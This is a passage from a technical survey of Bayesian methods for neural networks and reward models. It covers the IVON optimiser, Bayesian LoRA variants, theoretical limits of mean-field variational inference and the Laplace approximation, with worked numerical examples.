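The best width is therefore small where the loss curves sharply and close to the prior width where the loss is flat. In the one-weight example, H is about 0.21 and 1/s₀² is 1, which gives a width of 0.91, as before. If the curvature is available, the width can be computed from it without separate training.

IVON stores a mean m, a running average of the gradient, and a running average h of the curvature. One step goes as follows:

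1. Draw w = m + s × ε for every weight.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's average loss at w.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = g × (w − m) / s².
4. Mix g into the running gradient and ĥ into h.
5. Move m against the running gradient, with weight decay added, after dividing by h + δ.
6. Set s = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

Here δ is the weight decay, which takes the place of the prior. The effective sample size λ is normally set to the number of training examples, in which case IVON maximises the standard ELBO.

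Step 3 compares the random change to a weight with the resulting gradient. If the gradient is higher when the weight is above its mean, the loss curves upwards. The two draws in the example had gradients of −0.27 at w = 1 and −0.73 at w = −1, which give curvature estimates of −0.27 and +0.73. Their average, 0.23, is close to the true curvature of 0.25 at w = 0. The individual estimates vary so much that each is almost useless alone, and IVON therefore averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps.

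Some of these estimates are negative, and a negative average would put a negative number under the square root in step 6. IVON prevents this with a small correction. If x is the old value of h + δ and d is the change that ordinary averaging would make, the corrected value is (x² + (x + d)²) / (2x), which is positive for any d.

IVON needs about as much computation and memory as Adam, the most widely used optimiser for large networks. Both use one forward and one backward pass per step and store three numbers per weight, though IVON keeps the curvature where Adam keeps an average of squared gradients. An earlier method of the same kind took nearly twice as long because it had to square each example's gradient separately. On the small photograph classifier, IVON and AdamW, a standard version of Adam, both took 0.38 hours. On language models, IVON took about a fifth longer, a larger gap than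 Shen and colleagues' phrase "nearly identical" suggests. It took 18.5 hours against 15.0 on a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights, and 44.7 against 37.5 on one with 355 million. Shen and colleagues suspect that the additional sampling step and unoptimised code caused the difference.

The largest model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 773 million weights, trained from scratch on about 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW. A perplexity of 12.6 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 12.6 equally likely options. The gain was smaller on the smallest model, where IVON reached 17.9 and AdamW 18.1.

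On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, the image network ResNet-50 reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON and 75.2% with AdamW. Plain SGD, a stronger baseline for this kind of network, reached 76.6%. The expected calibration error was 0.022 for IVON, 0.066 for AdamW and 0.038 for SGD. The IVON figures come from averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from q. A single network with every weight at its mean reached 77.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.035. So the gain in accuracy came mostly from training with noisy weights, while much of the gain in calibration over SGD came from averaging predictions.

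That averaging is still expensive. IVON removes most of the extra cost of training, but 64 draws still mean 64 passes through the network.

IVON is also sensitive to its settings. When Shen and colleagues set the starting value of h to 0.001 on the small photograph classifier, the network did no better than guessing, while a value of 0.5 gave 92.7% accuracy. They did use 0.001 for GPT-2, where they also capped the size of each step. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds, even with the best settings from an exhaustive search. Those settings averaged curvature over only about 10,000 steps, which Shen and colleagues warn can make training unstable. The result is weak evidence about IVON run as they recommend, but it shows that even an exhaustive search can select settings that often diverge.

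### IVON on larger language models

Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used IVON on models ten times larger. They trained two 7-billion-weight language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Their best variant draws four weight settings from q and makes four attempts with each, which makes the attempts more varied.

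Across six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score from 43.0% to 44.0% on one model and from 45.4% to 46.9% on the other, with standard errors of up to half a point. On programming problems, the score rose from 13.8% to 15.2%. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with the standard method.

It is doubtful that q was still an approximate posterior in these experiments. Venkatkrishna and colleagues set λ to a billion for one of the models, although the mathematics dataset had only about 17,000 problems. For the same curvature, this makes the widths about 240 times narrower than λ = 17,000 would. A λ of 100 million made the best variant collapse. The curvature had also barely changed during the earlier fine-tuning on worked examples, where fewer than 8% of the values ended more than 10% away from the starting constant, so the widths at that stage came mostly from the initial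 settings rather than the data. The learning during reinforcement learning did matter, because fixed noise of the same overall size gave worse results than the standard method.

*Train for Many, Update with One* (2026) also uses IVON for reasoning. It trains the distribution over weights for when a model gets several attempts at a problem, but samples only one set of weights per update.

### Variational inference over LoRA weights

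Most work on language models applies variational inference to a much smaller set of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so fine-tuning trains only 65,536 weights. Ordinary LoRA finds a single value for each of these, while the Bayesian versions learn a distribution over them, which *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes as far more tractable than inference over W₀. Sampling methods still require too much computation for the millions of LoRA weights in a full model, according to *C-LoRA* (2025), and variational inference is a practical compromise. The frozen weights have no distribution, so the result captures only uncertainty about the fine-tuning.

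Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation (BLoB, 2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to LoRA. It learns a mean and a width for every entry of A and treats B as fixed. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces AdamW with IVON, which gives widths for both matrices and requires changing only a few lines of code. IVON's sampling and updating took 1.5 milliseconds per training step, compared with 167 milliseconds for the rest of the step.

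They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The averages were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1 | 10.9 |
| BLoB, average of 10 draws | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8 | 13.3 |
| IVON, average of 10 draws | 80.7 | 10.1 |

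IVON was the most accurate, while BLoB was better calibrated but lost accuracy when it averaged draws. A Laplace approximation added after AdamW training reached 79.2% accuracy with a calibration error of 8.2%. Cong and colleagues also pruned the IVON model, but not the others, after training by setting to zero the 10% of weights in each matrix with the largest variance. They report that this step alone noticeably improves calibration, so some of IVON's advantage over AdamW is due to pruning.

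A reward model under optimisation has to score texts unlike its training data, so results on unfamiliar questions are more relevant to it. Cong and colleagues tested their models, which were trained on elementary science questions, on college-level chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. Accuracy was about 42% with both AdamW and IVON. Calibration error was 34% with AdamW but 12% with the variational methods, IVON and BLoB, using 10 draws. The test questions were still multiple-choice, which makes calibration easy to check. Training a reward model would only require replacing the multiple-choice loss with the Bradley–Terry loss.

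If A and B both have Gaussian distributions, their product is not Gaussian, which Cong and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. In *BaLoRA* (2026), only A is random, so the layer's output is exactly Gaussian for a given input. A small additional network sets the amount of noise based on the input, so unusual text can receive more uncertainty than familiar text. *C-LoRA* also makes the uncertainty depend on the input. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses inducing weights, a small set of auxiliary variables that represent the distribution over the larger matrices.

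Other methods describe uncertainty with far fewer parameters. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, IVON learns 65,536 widths and BLoB 32,768. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) uses eight noise levels. The product BA is a sum of eight components, each a column of B times a row of A, and all the entries in a component share one ratio of noise to size. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a single variance. It puts a Gaussian of equal width in every direction around a trained adapter and searches for the largest acceptable variance. Under mild conditions, this search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference.

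*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea behind dropout. Its method, DALorRA, gives A and B fixed values and each of the eight components a random on/off switch. Unlike the usual dropout rate, the probability that each switch is on is learned in training, by maximising the ELBO. If the prior probability is 0.5, keeping a component on with probability 0.9 adds 0.37 to the KL penalty, so training will do this only if the component raises the expected log-likelihood of the whole dataset by more than 0.37. At prediction time, the method averages over ten random settings of the switches.

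## What errors does variational inference introduce?

Variational inference can approximate the posterior over the weights poorly for two reasons. The approximating family may contain nothing close to the posterior, or it may contain a good approximation that the optimisation doesn't select. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) test for these problems separately. They apply both tests to the network's predictions, because an error in the weights matters only if it changes the outputs.

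### Two correlated weights

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, detail and politeness, with one weight for each. In every pair that people have compared, one answer was a unit more detailed and the other a unit more polite. These comparisons inform us about the difference between the two weights but not about their sum. Say the weights have independent priors with variance 1.9, so their sum and difference both start with a variance of 3.8. The comparisons then reduce the variance of the difference to 0.2. If the posterior is Gaussian, each weight now has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9.

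A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent correlations between weights. If the posterior over two reward weights is Gaussian with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the closest mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is how much one weight would still vary if we knew the other exactly. A wider approximation would cover settings that the posterior makes very unlikely, such as a high weight on detail with a low one on politeness. The KL divergence penalises this heavily because it averages over the approximation.

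| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 |

If one answer is a unit more detailed and a unit more polite than another, the gap between their scores is the sum of the two weights. The standard deviation of this gap should be 1.95, but mean-field gives 0.62. It also gives 0.62 for the kind of pair that people compared, where the correct value is 0.45. The model is too confident about comparisons that nobody has made and not confident enough about familiar ones. If developers subtract one standard deviation from each gap as a precaution, the penalty for the unfamiliar pair is less than a third of what it should be. A system that asks people about the most uncertain comparisons would rank the two kinds of pair equally, although the correct variance for the unfamiliar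 kind is 19 times that for the familiar kind.

Variational inference is known for being overconfident, and this is true for individual weights. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the best factorised fit underestimates the variance of each component and the entropy of the whole distribution. The variance of predictions can be too high as well as too low, because predictions combine many weights. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study linear regression with a Gaussian prior, where the exact posterior is available. The mean-field mean is exact in this case, so only the variance is wrong. They prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the posterior, is always 1. In the example, the mean-field variance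 is 0.1 times the exact variance for the sum and 1.9 times the exact variance for the difference.

Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this result, but it implies that if the variance is too small in many directions, it must be far too large in a few others. With a prior that treats all the weights alike, those few include the direction in which the training data vary most. The mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is therefore never smaller than the exact variance.

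The excess variance can be very large in a model with many weights. Suppose the prior variance is 1 in every direction, and the data reduce it to 0.01 in only one direction, to which all the weights contribute equally. Mean-field gives a variance of 0.02 in that direction with two weights, and 0.91 with 1,024 weights, almost as if there were no data. In a simulation with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues could barely distinguish the mean-field prediction from the prior.

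A common remedy is a cold posterior, which narrows the whole distribution by a constant factor. In the two-weight example, multiplying the variances by 0.53 corrects the variance of the difference but leaves the sum with a variance of 0.2 instead of 3.8. Multiplying them by 10 corrects the variance of the sum but makes the variance of the difference 19 times too large. On several real regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that the best factor was below 1 for test points similar to the training data and often above 1 for unusual ones. A developer who tunes the factor on held-out comparisons similar to the training data would therefore make the model even more overconfident about unusual answers.

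### Uncertainty between two groups of data

A network trained on two well-separated groups of points should be less certain in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, neither of the two most common approximating families can in general represent this added uncertainty.

- For a mean-field Gaussian, take two inputs p and q such that the line between them passes through the origin. At any point on the line that is closer to the origin than both p and q, the variance of the output is at most the variance at p plus the variance at q. The same bound holds if the line crosses, at right angles, the plane where one input coordinate is zero, for points closer to that plane than both ends.
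- For Monte Carlo dropout that never switches off the inputs themselves, the variance is a convex function of the input. Along any straight line, it never exceeds the larger of the values at the two ends.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, then between them it is at most 0.14 under mean-field and 0.1 under dropout, however far apart p and q are. These limits come from the variational family alone, so a better prior or optimiser cannot remove them.

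The proof starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant b. With the first-layer weights held fixed and the output weights wᵢ independent, the variances add:

Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b).

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of unit i, which is zero on one side of a boundary and increases linearly on the other. Its square is convex, and so is any sum of such squares with positive coefficients. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Under dropout the first-layer weights are fixed, so this completes the proof. Under mean-field they vary too, which adds a term that isn't convex, but Foong and colleagues show that this term is still restricted enough to give the bound.

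Correlations between the output weights would remove the limit. For example, three units with outputs max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1) could have output weights z, −2z and z, where z is random with variance 1. The variance of the network's output is then 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0, and 0 at x = 1, where the contributions cancel. If the three weights kept these variances but were independent, the output variances at the same points would be 0, 1 and 8.

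The lack of a hump in uncertainty between clusters of data would not be an error if the exact posterior also lacked one, as it does in linear regression. Foong and colleagues checked this on two clusters of points in the plane, using a network with 50 hidden units. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and also computed the exact answer for an infinitely wide network, whose posterior is a Gaussian process with explicit formulas for its predictions. The two results were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

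### Deeper networks can express it but often don't learn it

In principle, this limitation disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough network of this depth, with independent Gaussian weights, can approximate any continuous average output and any continuous variance arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. In their construction, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired average and another computes the square root of the desired variance. The output weight of the second unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other weights have variance close to 0.

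This result covers the mean and variance of the output at each input, but not the covariance between outputs at different inputs. A reward model needs that covariance too, because the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores. In the construction, all the uncertainty comes from a single random weight. If two answers had equally uncertain scores, the difference between those scores would therefore have almost no uncertainty, even if the answers were otherwise unrelated.

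Networks trained on the ELBO often don't find a good approximation even when one exists. Foong and colleagues measured the standard deviation at 300 points on a line through the two clusters, for networks of different depths, and compared it with the infinitely wide reference. Between the clusters, mean-field and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten, while at the clusters they were somewhat underconfident. Extra layers did not help. When the researchers started training from weights that already gave roughly the right average and variance, maximising the ELBO removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters. This suggests that the problem comes at least partly from the objective, not only from the optimiser getting stuck.

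The error can make active learning fail, which is one of the main uses of a posterior over rewards. Foong and colleagues tested this on 11,934 measurements from a naval dataset with 14 input variables. Each method started with five random points and then added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the point where its uncertainty was highest. The table shows the prediction error on held-out data. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

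| Method | One hidden layer, chosen points | One hidden layer, random points | Four hidden layers, chosen points | Four hidden layers, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide reference | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, mean-field never picked points from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others, and picked too many from the outer clusters. It did far worse than random selection. With four hidden layers, it did about as well as random selection, while exact inference cut the error to a third. Foong and colleagues say that uncertainty between groups of data matters most in problems with few input variables, so the theorems apply less directly to a reward model whose input is a long text. The experiment is still a reason for concern, because mean-field used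 the same model and data as exact inference but lost all of exact inference's advantage over random selection.

### Very wide networks can ignore the data

A different error appears as networks get wider, because the KL penalty for learning the same function can grow. For example, a linear network with one input and one hidden layer of M units outputs a slope times the input. The slope is the sum of one product of two weights from each unit, divided by √M to keep the prior variance of the output constant. Giving the slope a mean of s raises the KL penalty by at least s√M, however the slope is divided among the units. For a mean slope of 1, that is at least 10 with 100 units and 100 with 10,000 units.

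The gain in fit does not grow with the number of units, M. Suppose there are 100 observations with noise of variance 1, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and the best-fitting slope is 1. Then an average slope of s improves the fit term by at most 100s. Beyond 10,000 units, any non-zero average slope increases the penalty by more than it improves the fit, so the best mean-field approximation has an average prediction of zero for every input. The exact posterior of a very wide network would put the slope at 0.99, give or take 0.1. The threshold comes from *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026), which analyses linear networks in detail.

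Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove the general result. As the width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior. The conditions are as follows:

- The network is fully connected, with any fixed number of layers, and the prior on the weights is an independent standard Gaussian.
- The activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and its slope is bounded. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, as does the sigmoid after subtracting a constant.
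- The data have Gaussian noise of constant variance.
- The dataset stays fixed while the width grows.

The proof uses the fact that the prior belongs to the mean-field family. Its divergence from itself is zero, and its fit to the data settles at a fixed level as the network widens. The best approximation must have an ELBO at least as high, so its divergence from the prior is at most some constant K at every width. Since the divergence penalises the squared means of the weights, K also limits the average output. With one hidden layer of M units and inputs whose coordinates have a mean square of 1, the limit is about 0.94K/√M. If K is 10, the average output is at most 0.94 with 100 units and 0.0094 with a million.

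For other kinds of data, including yes/no outcomes modeled with a logistic curve, Coker and colleagues prove a weaker result: the mean and variance of the output converge to those of the prior. Their proof assumes one network output per observation, but a preference comparison involves two. The argument still applies because the log-probability of a choice is never above zero and its average under the prior also converges to a constant.

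Real reward models don't meet the other conditions. Large language models use activations that are not odd, and for such activations Coker and colleagues construct datasets on which the average prediction stays away from the prior at any width. With ReLU units, the average output of a hidden unit under the prior is positive and depends on the input. In a network of width M, raising the mean of every output weight by 1/√M therefore changes the prediction while adding only 0.5 to the divergence, whatever the width. Even so, their ReLU networks fit worse as width increased on every dataset they tried.

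The amount of data also matters. For one hidden layer, the bound from Coker and colleagues guarantees a return to the prior only if the width is much larger than the square of the number of observations. With 50,000 comparisons, that means billions of units. They describe their bounds as too loose for ordinary widths, and networks can return to the prior at much smaller widths when data are scarce. With two observations, at −1 and +1, the average predictions of networks with about 1,000 units were within about 0.01 of the prior. In an earlier workshop paper, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), starting from means that already fitted the data made little difference.

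Symmetries of the network also bias variational inference towards the prior. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) compares an ordinary mean-field approximation with one that spreads the same distribution over all the equivalent settings of the weights. If the 64! reordered copies of a 64-unit layer don't overlap, spreading over all of them would reduce the KL penalty by log(64!), or about 205, without changing the predictions. A mean-field Gaussian centred on one copy keeps the full penalty. The prior is already symmetric and has no such excess, so the objective favours approximations close to it. To offset 205, the network would have to go from guessing to certainty on about 300 preference comparisons.

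Many implementations respond by multiplying the KL penalty by a number below 1, the temperature. Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that, for linear networks, no temperature of the form τ/M^c, with τ and c fixed, recovers both the average and the variance. The average starts to change once the temperature falls to the order of 1/√M, but the variance does so only at the order of 1/M. In one simulated example, the exact posterior had an average of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25 at the test point. A temperature that gave the right average left the variance at its prior value of 0.5. A lower temperature gave the right variance but an average of 2.05, the value from fitting the data with no prior.

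### Can depth make up for independence?

The most optimistic reply is that large networks do not need correlated weights. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that a deep network with independent weights can behave like a shallower one with correlated weights. Suppose the two-feature reward model had an extra layer, so that the weight on detail was b × a₁ and the weight on politeness was b × a₂. Let a₁, a₂ and b be independent with mean 1, let b have variance 0.9, and let a₁ and a₂ each have variance 0.053. The two products then each have variance 1, and the shared factor b gives them a covariance of 0.9, as in the correlated posterior.

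Farquhar and colleagues prove that with three layers of weights in a linear network, every pair of entries in the combined weight matrix can be correlated. The matrix variate Gaussian, a standard family of correlated Gaussians, is a special case of the distributions this matrix can have. They extend part of this result to networks with piecewise-linear activations such as the leaky ReLU. They also prove that a wide enough network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match the full posterior distribution of the output at each input, whereas the result of Foong and colleagues covers only the mean and variance.

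These results concern what the family contains, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find a good approximation within it. They note that their construction may need enormous width and very small weight variances, both of which can give a very low ELBO. A network with hyperbolic tangent units meets the conditions of both their theorem and that of Coker and colleagues. When such a network is very wide, a good mean-field approximation therefore exists, but the one with the highest ELBO ignores the data.

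*Liberty or Depth* gives some experimental support to the optimistic view. Farquhar and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They fitted two Gaussians to a single peak of each posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. The extra error from leaving out the correlations was large in shallow networks and nearly vanished after about four layers. Foong and colleagues object that this error, which was measured in the weights, need not reflect the error in the predictions.

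Farquhar and colleagues also compared published results on ImageNet, where neither mean-field nor correlated approximations were clearly better. One mean-field method was slightly more accurate than a correlated one (67.4% against 66.4%) and better calibrated. For SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, the version without correlations was as accurate or slightly more so, but its calibration error was about twice as high on both networks (0.046 against 0.020, and 0.057 against 0.028). This calibration gap is difficult to reconcile with the claim that correlations hardly matter in large models, at least for anyone who wants good uncertainty estimates as well as accuracy.

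*Is Mean-field Good Enough for Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks?*, a 2020 blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, concludes that mean-field is probably too restrictive in small networks. For larger ones, it recommends working on other obstacles, such as noisy gradients.

### A correlated family with two variances

Another response is to build the correlations into the family with little extra computation. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) divides the directions in weight space into two groups. A small change to the weights leaves the loss on every training example unchanged if it is in the first group, and changes the loss on at least one example if it is in the second. The approximation is a Gaussian with one variance for each group, both learned along with the means.

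In the two-weight example, raising both weights together doesn't affect any recorded comparison, but raising one and lowering the other does. A variance of 1.9 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second (taking both directions to have unit length) reproduces the exact posterior, in which each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Mean-field also has two variances, but it assigns them to the individual weights instead of to these two directions.

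In a large network, it is hard to find the two groups of directions without storing a huge matrix. VIKING draws a random change to all the weights and solves a least-squares problem to split it into a part that leaves the losses unchanged and a remainder. It multiplies each part by its own standard deviation and adds both to the means. A full solution would need at least one pass through the dataset for every draw, and the directions shift whenever the means move, so VIKING uses only the current batch and carries the previous draw forward, mixed with fresh noise.

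On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with VIKING reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for IVON and 82.4% for ordinary training. Its average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.41, compared with 0.82 for IVON and 0.54 for ordinary training. VIKING also beat IVON on both measures on a network with 21.7 million weights, though IVON had the better log-likelihood on handwritten digits. Fadel and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of clothes and tested them on handwritten digits. VIKING assigned higher uncertainty to a digit than to a piece of clothing about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for IVON.

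The calibration errors that Fadel and colleagues report are hard to interpret. On handwritten digits, the ordinary network is right 98.6% of the time with an average confidence of 99.6%, so its expected calibration error, as usually defined, could not exceed 1.8%, but they report 24.7%. The log-likelihoods are therefore safer to compare.

VIKING needs several extra backward passes per training step, and the largest network it was tested on is hundreds of times smaller than a 7-billion-weight reward model. Fadel and colleagues also say that describing a whole network's uncertainty with two numbers is arguably too simple. For example, a reward model might be trained on thousands of comparisons about politeness and three about legal accuracy. VIKING would assign the same variance to the weight directions for both topics because both affect the training loss.

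*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) models correlations between weights with a method closer to LoRA. It writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learns distributions over their entries. Weights that depend on the same entry then vary together, much as the products with b do in the two-layer example. As with LoRA, this takes far fewer parameters than treating every weight separately.

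### Why IVON can still do well

IVON uses a mean-field Gaussian, so all these theorems about the family apply to it, yet Shen and colleagues matched or beat standard optimisers with it on GPT-2 and ImageNet. Their results are compatible with the theorems partly because the conditions differ. The theorem on wide networks assumes odd activations and a dataset that stays fixed as the width grows. GPT-2 and ResNet-50 do not use odd activations, and Shen and colleagues trained them on about 50 billion tokens and 1.2 million photographs respectively. With that much data, the fit term far outweighs the penalty.

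The benchmarks also test the variances only weakly. Accuracy and perplexity depend mostly on the means, which a mean-field approximation can get right even when its variances are wrong. Calibration on ordinary test data depends on the variances, but mainly on their overall size for familiar inputs, which a single number can adjust. In IVON that number is the effective sample size λ, and halving it doubles every variance. Cong and colleagues point out that users can lower λ after training to get more varied outputs. This is useful in practice, but it makes the width of the distribution partly the user's choice and not a measure of how much the data have determined.

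Smaller experiments that examine the uncertainty directly are less favourable to IVON. Fadel and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it learned nearly identical variances for all the weights, which suggests that the variances did not reflect which weights the data determine. On ten points from a sine curve, it fitted the data well, but the spread of its predictions gave little indication of where the data ended. Odgers and colleagues trained two IVON networks on a similar curve, with 16 and 512 units per layer. Both fitted reasonably well, but the larger network was noticeably less certain where it had data, as their analysis of linear regression predicts.

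Random variation in the weights can therefore improve a network even if it approximates the posterior poorly. Farquhar (2022) argues in his thesis, *Understanding approximation for Bayesian inference in neural networks*, that researchers should judge an approximation by how useful it is for a particular dataset and decision. IVON does well by that standard when the task is to predict the next word or label a photograph. Choosing which comparison to ask a person about is more like the naval experiment, because the ranking of uncertainties matters in both. In that experiment, mean-field inference did no better than random selection, even with four hidden layers.

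## What do Laplace approximations, ensembles and sampling do instead?

Unlike variational inference, a Laplace approximation trains a single network in the usual way, then measures the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. A deep ensemble trains several networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Sampling methods move through weight space and record the weights they visit, so they don't have to assume a shape for the posterior.

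### The Laplace approximation

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights ends near a peak of the posterior, at some weight setting w*. Near a peak, a quadratic curve approximates the log posterior well. The first-order term of the expansion vanishes because the slope at a peak is zero, as *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023) notes in its derivation. That leaves

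log p(w | D) ≈ log p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at w*, which is the curvature of the total training loss, including the penalty. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. The evidence again drops out because it is constant in w.

In the earlier one-weight model, with a prior of width 1 and one vote for A, the posterior peaks at a score gap of w = 0.40. The curvature there is 0.24 from the vote plus 1 from the prior, so the approximation has a width of 1/√1.24, or 0.90. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91.

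The Gaussian also gives an estimate of the evidence, from the height and width of the peak. In this example the estimate is 0.496, and the true value is 0.5. Developers can compute this estimate for several prior widths and keep the width with the highest estimate, without setting any data aside.

The Laplace approximation is worse when the posterior is lopsided. A vote for A makes large negative gaps very unlikely but does little to limit the size of a positive gap. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it can't match this shape. With a prior of width 5, the Laplace approximation has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 2.8, while the exact values are 3.8 and 3.3. The approximation gives B a 21% probability of being the better answer, compared with 11% under the exact posterior.

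### Predicting with a linearised network

In a real network, H contains second derivatives of the score with respect to every pair of weights, which nobody can compute in practice. Each comparison contributes two terms to H. One is the curvature of the score gap as the weights change, multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. The other needs only first derivatives. The generalised Gauss–Newton approximation drops the first term and keeps the second:

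H ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ + I/s₀².

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, gᵢ is the gradient of the score gap with respect to the weights, I is the identity matrix and s₀ is the prior width. This version never produces a negative variance, whereas the exact H can if training stops before reaching a peak.

The dropped term would be zero if the model predicted every choice perfectly. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, reject that justification, because perfect prediction is unrealistic and would be a sign of overfitting. The term is also zero if the score is linear in the weights. They therefore interpret Gauss–Newton as a change of model, which replaces the network r by a linear approximation around w*:

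r_lin(x, w) = r(x, w*) + g(x)ᵀ(w − w*).

They conclude that predictions should also use the linear model. The choice can matter a lot even in the simplest two-layer network, where the gap between A and B is a × b. Suppose one person picks A and the prior width is 1.93, which puts a posterior peak at a = b = 1. Raising a and lowering b by the same small amount hardly changes the product, so Gauss–Newton finds no curvature from the data in that direction and makes the Gaussian very wide there. But the product does fall as the weights move further apart, so the average of a × b under this Gaussian is −0.1, although the trained network has a gap of 1. With the exact curvature, the average would be 1.3. The linearised network computes 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1), which averages exactly 1 with a standard deviation of 1.7.

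Immer and colleagues found the same problem in a small classifier with two weights, where they drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The Gaussian approximation extended into regions that the true posterior excludes, and some networks drawn from those regions made extremely wrong predictions. The linearised predictions were close to the exact ones. On several standard classification datasets, the linearised version also performed much better than the original network with the same Gaussian.

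For a reward model, linearisation gives the variance of a score gap directly as gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that gap. This requires a gradient with respect to all the uncertain weights for every new pair, whereas an ordinary prediction needs only forward passes. Language models also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. According to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), linearised Laplace gives networks with these layers a well-defined predictive distribution only if one also refits the linear model and readjusts the prior width.

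### Shrinking the curvature matrix

MacKay used the full matrix H when he brought the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992. For a modern network, H would take exabytes to store, and even the blocks for individual layers are usually too large. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) ignores correlations between layers and approximates each layer's block with two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) explains that for a layer with D inputs and G outputs, this reduces the number of entries from the order of D²G² to D² + G². A 4,096 by 4,096 layer then needs 34 million entries instead of 2.8 × 10^14.

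KFAC is exact only for a single data point. With more data, it multiplies the average input factor by the average gradient factor instead of averaging their products, so it loses the information about which inputs go with which gradients. For example, if one comparison has an input factor of 1 and a gradient factor of 3, and another has 3 and 1, the average product is 3, but KFAC multiplies the two average factors, 2 and 2, and gets 4.

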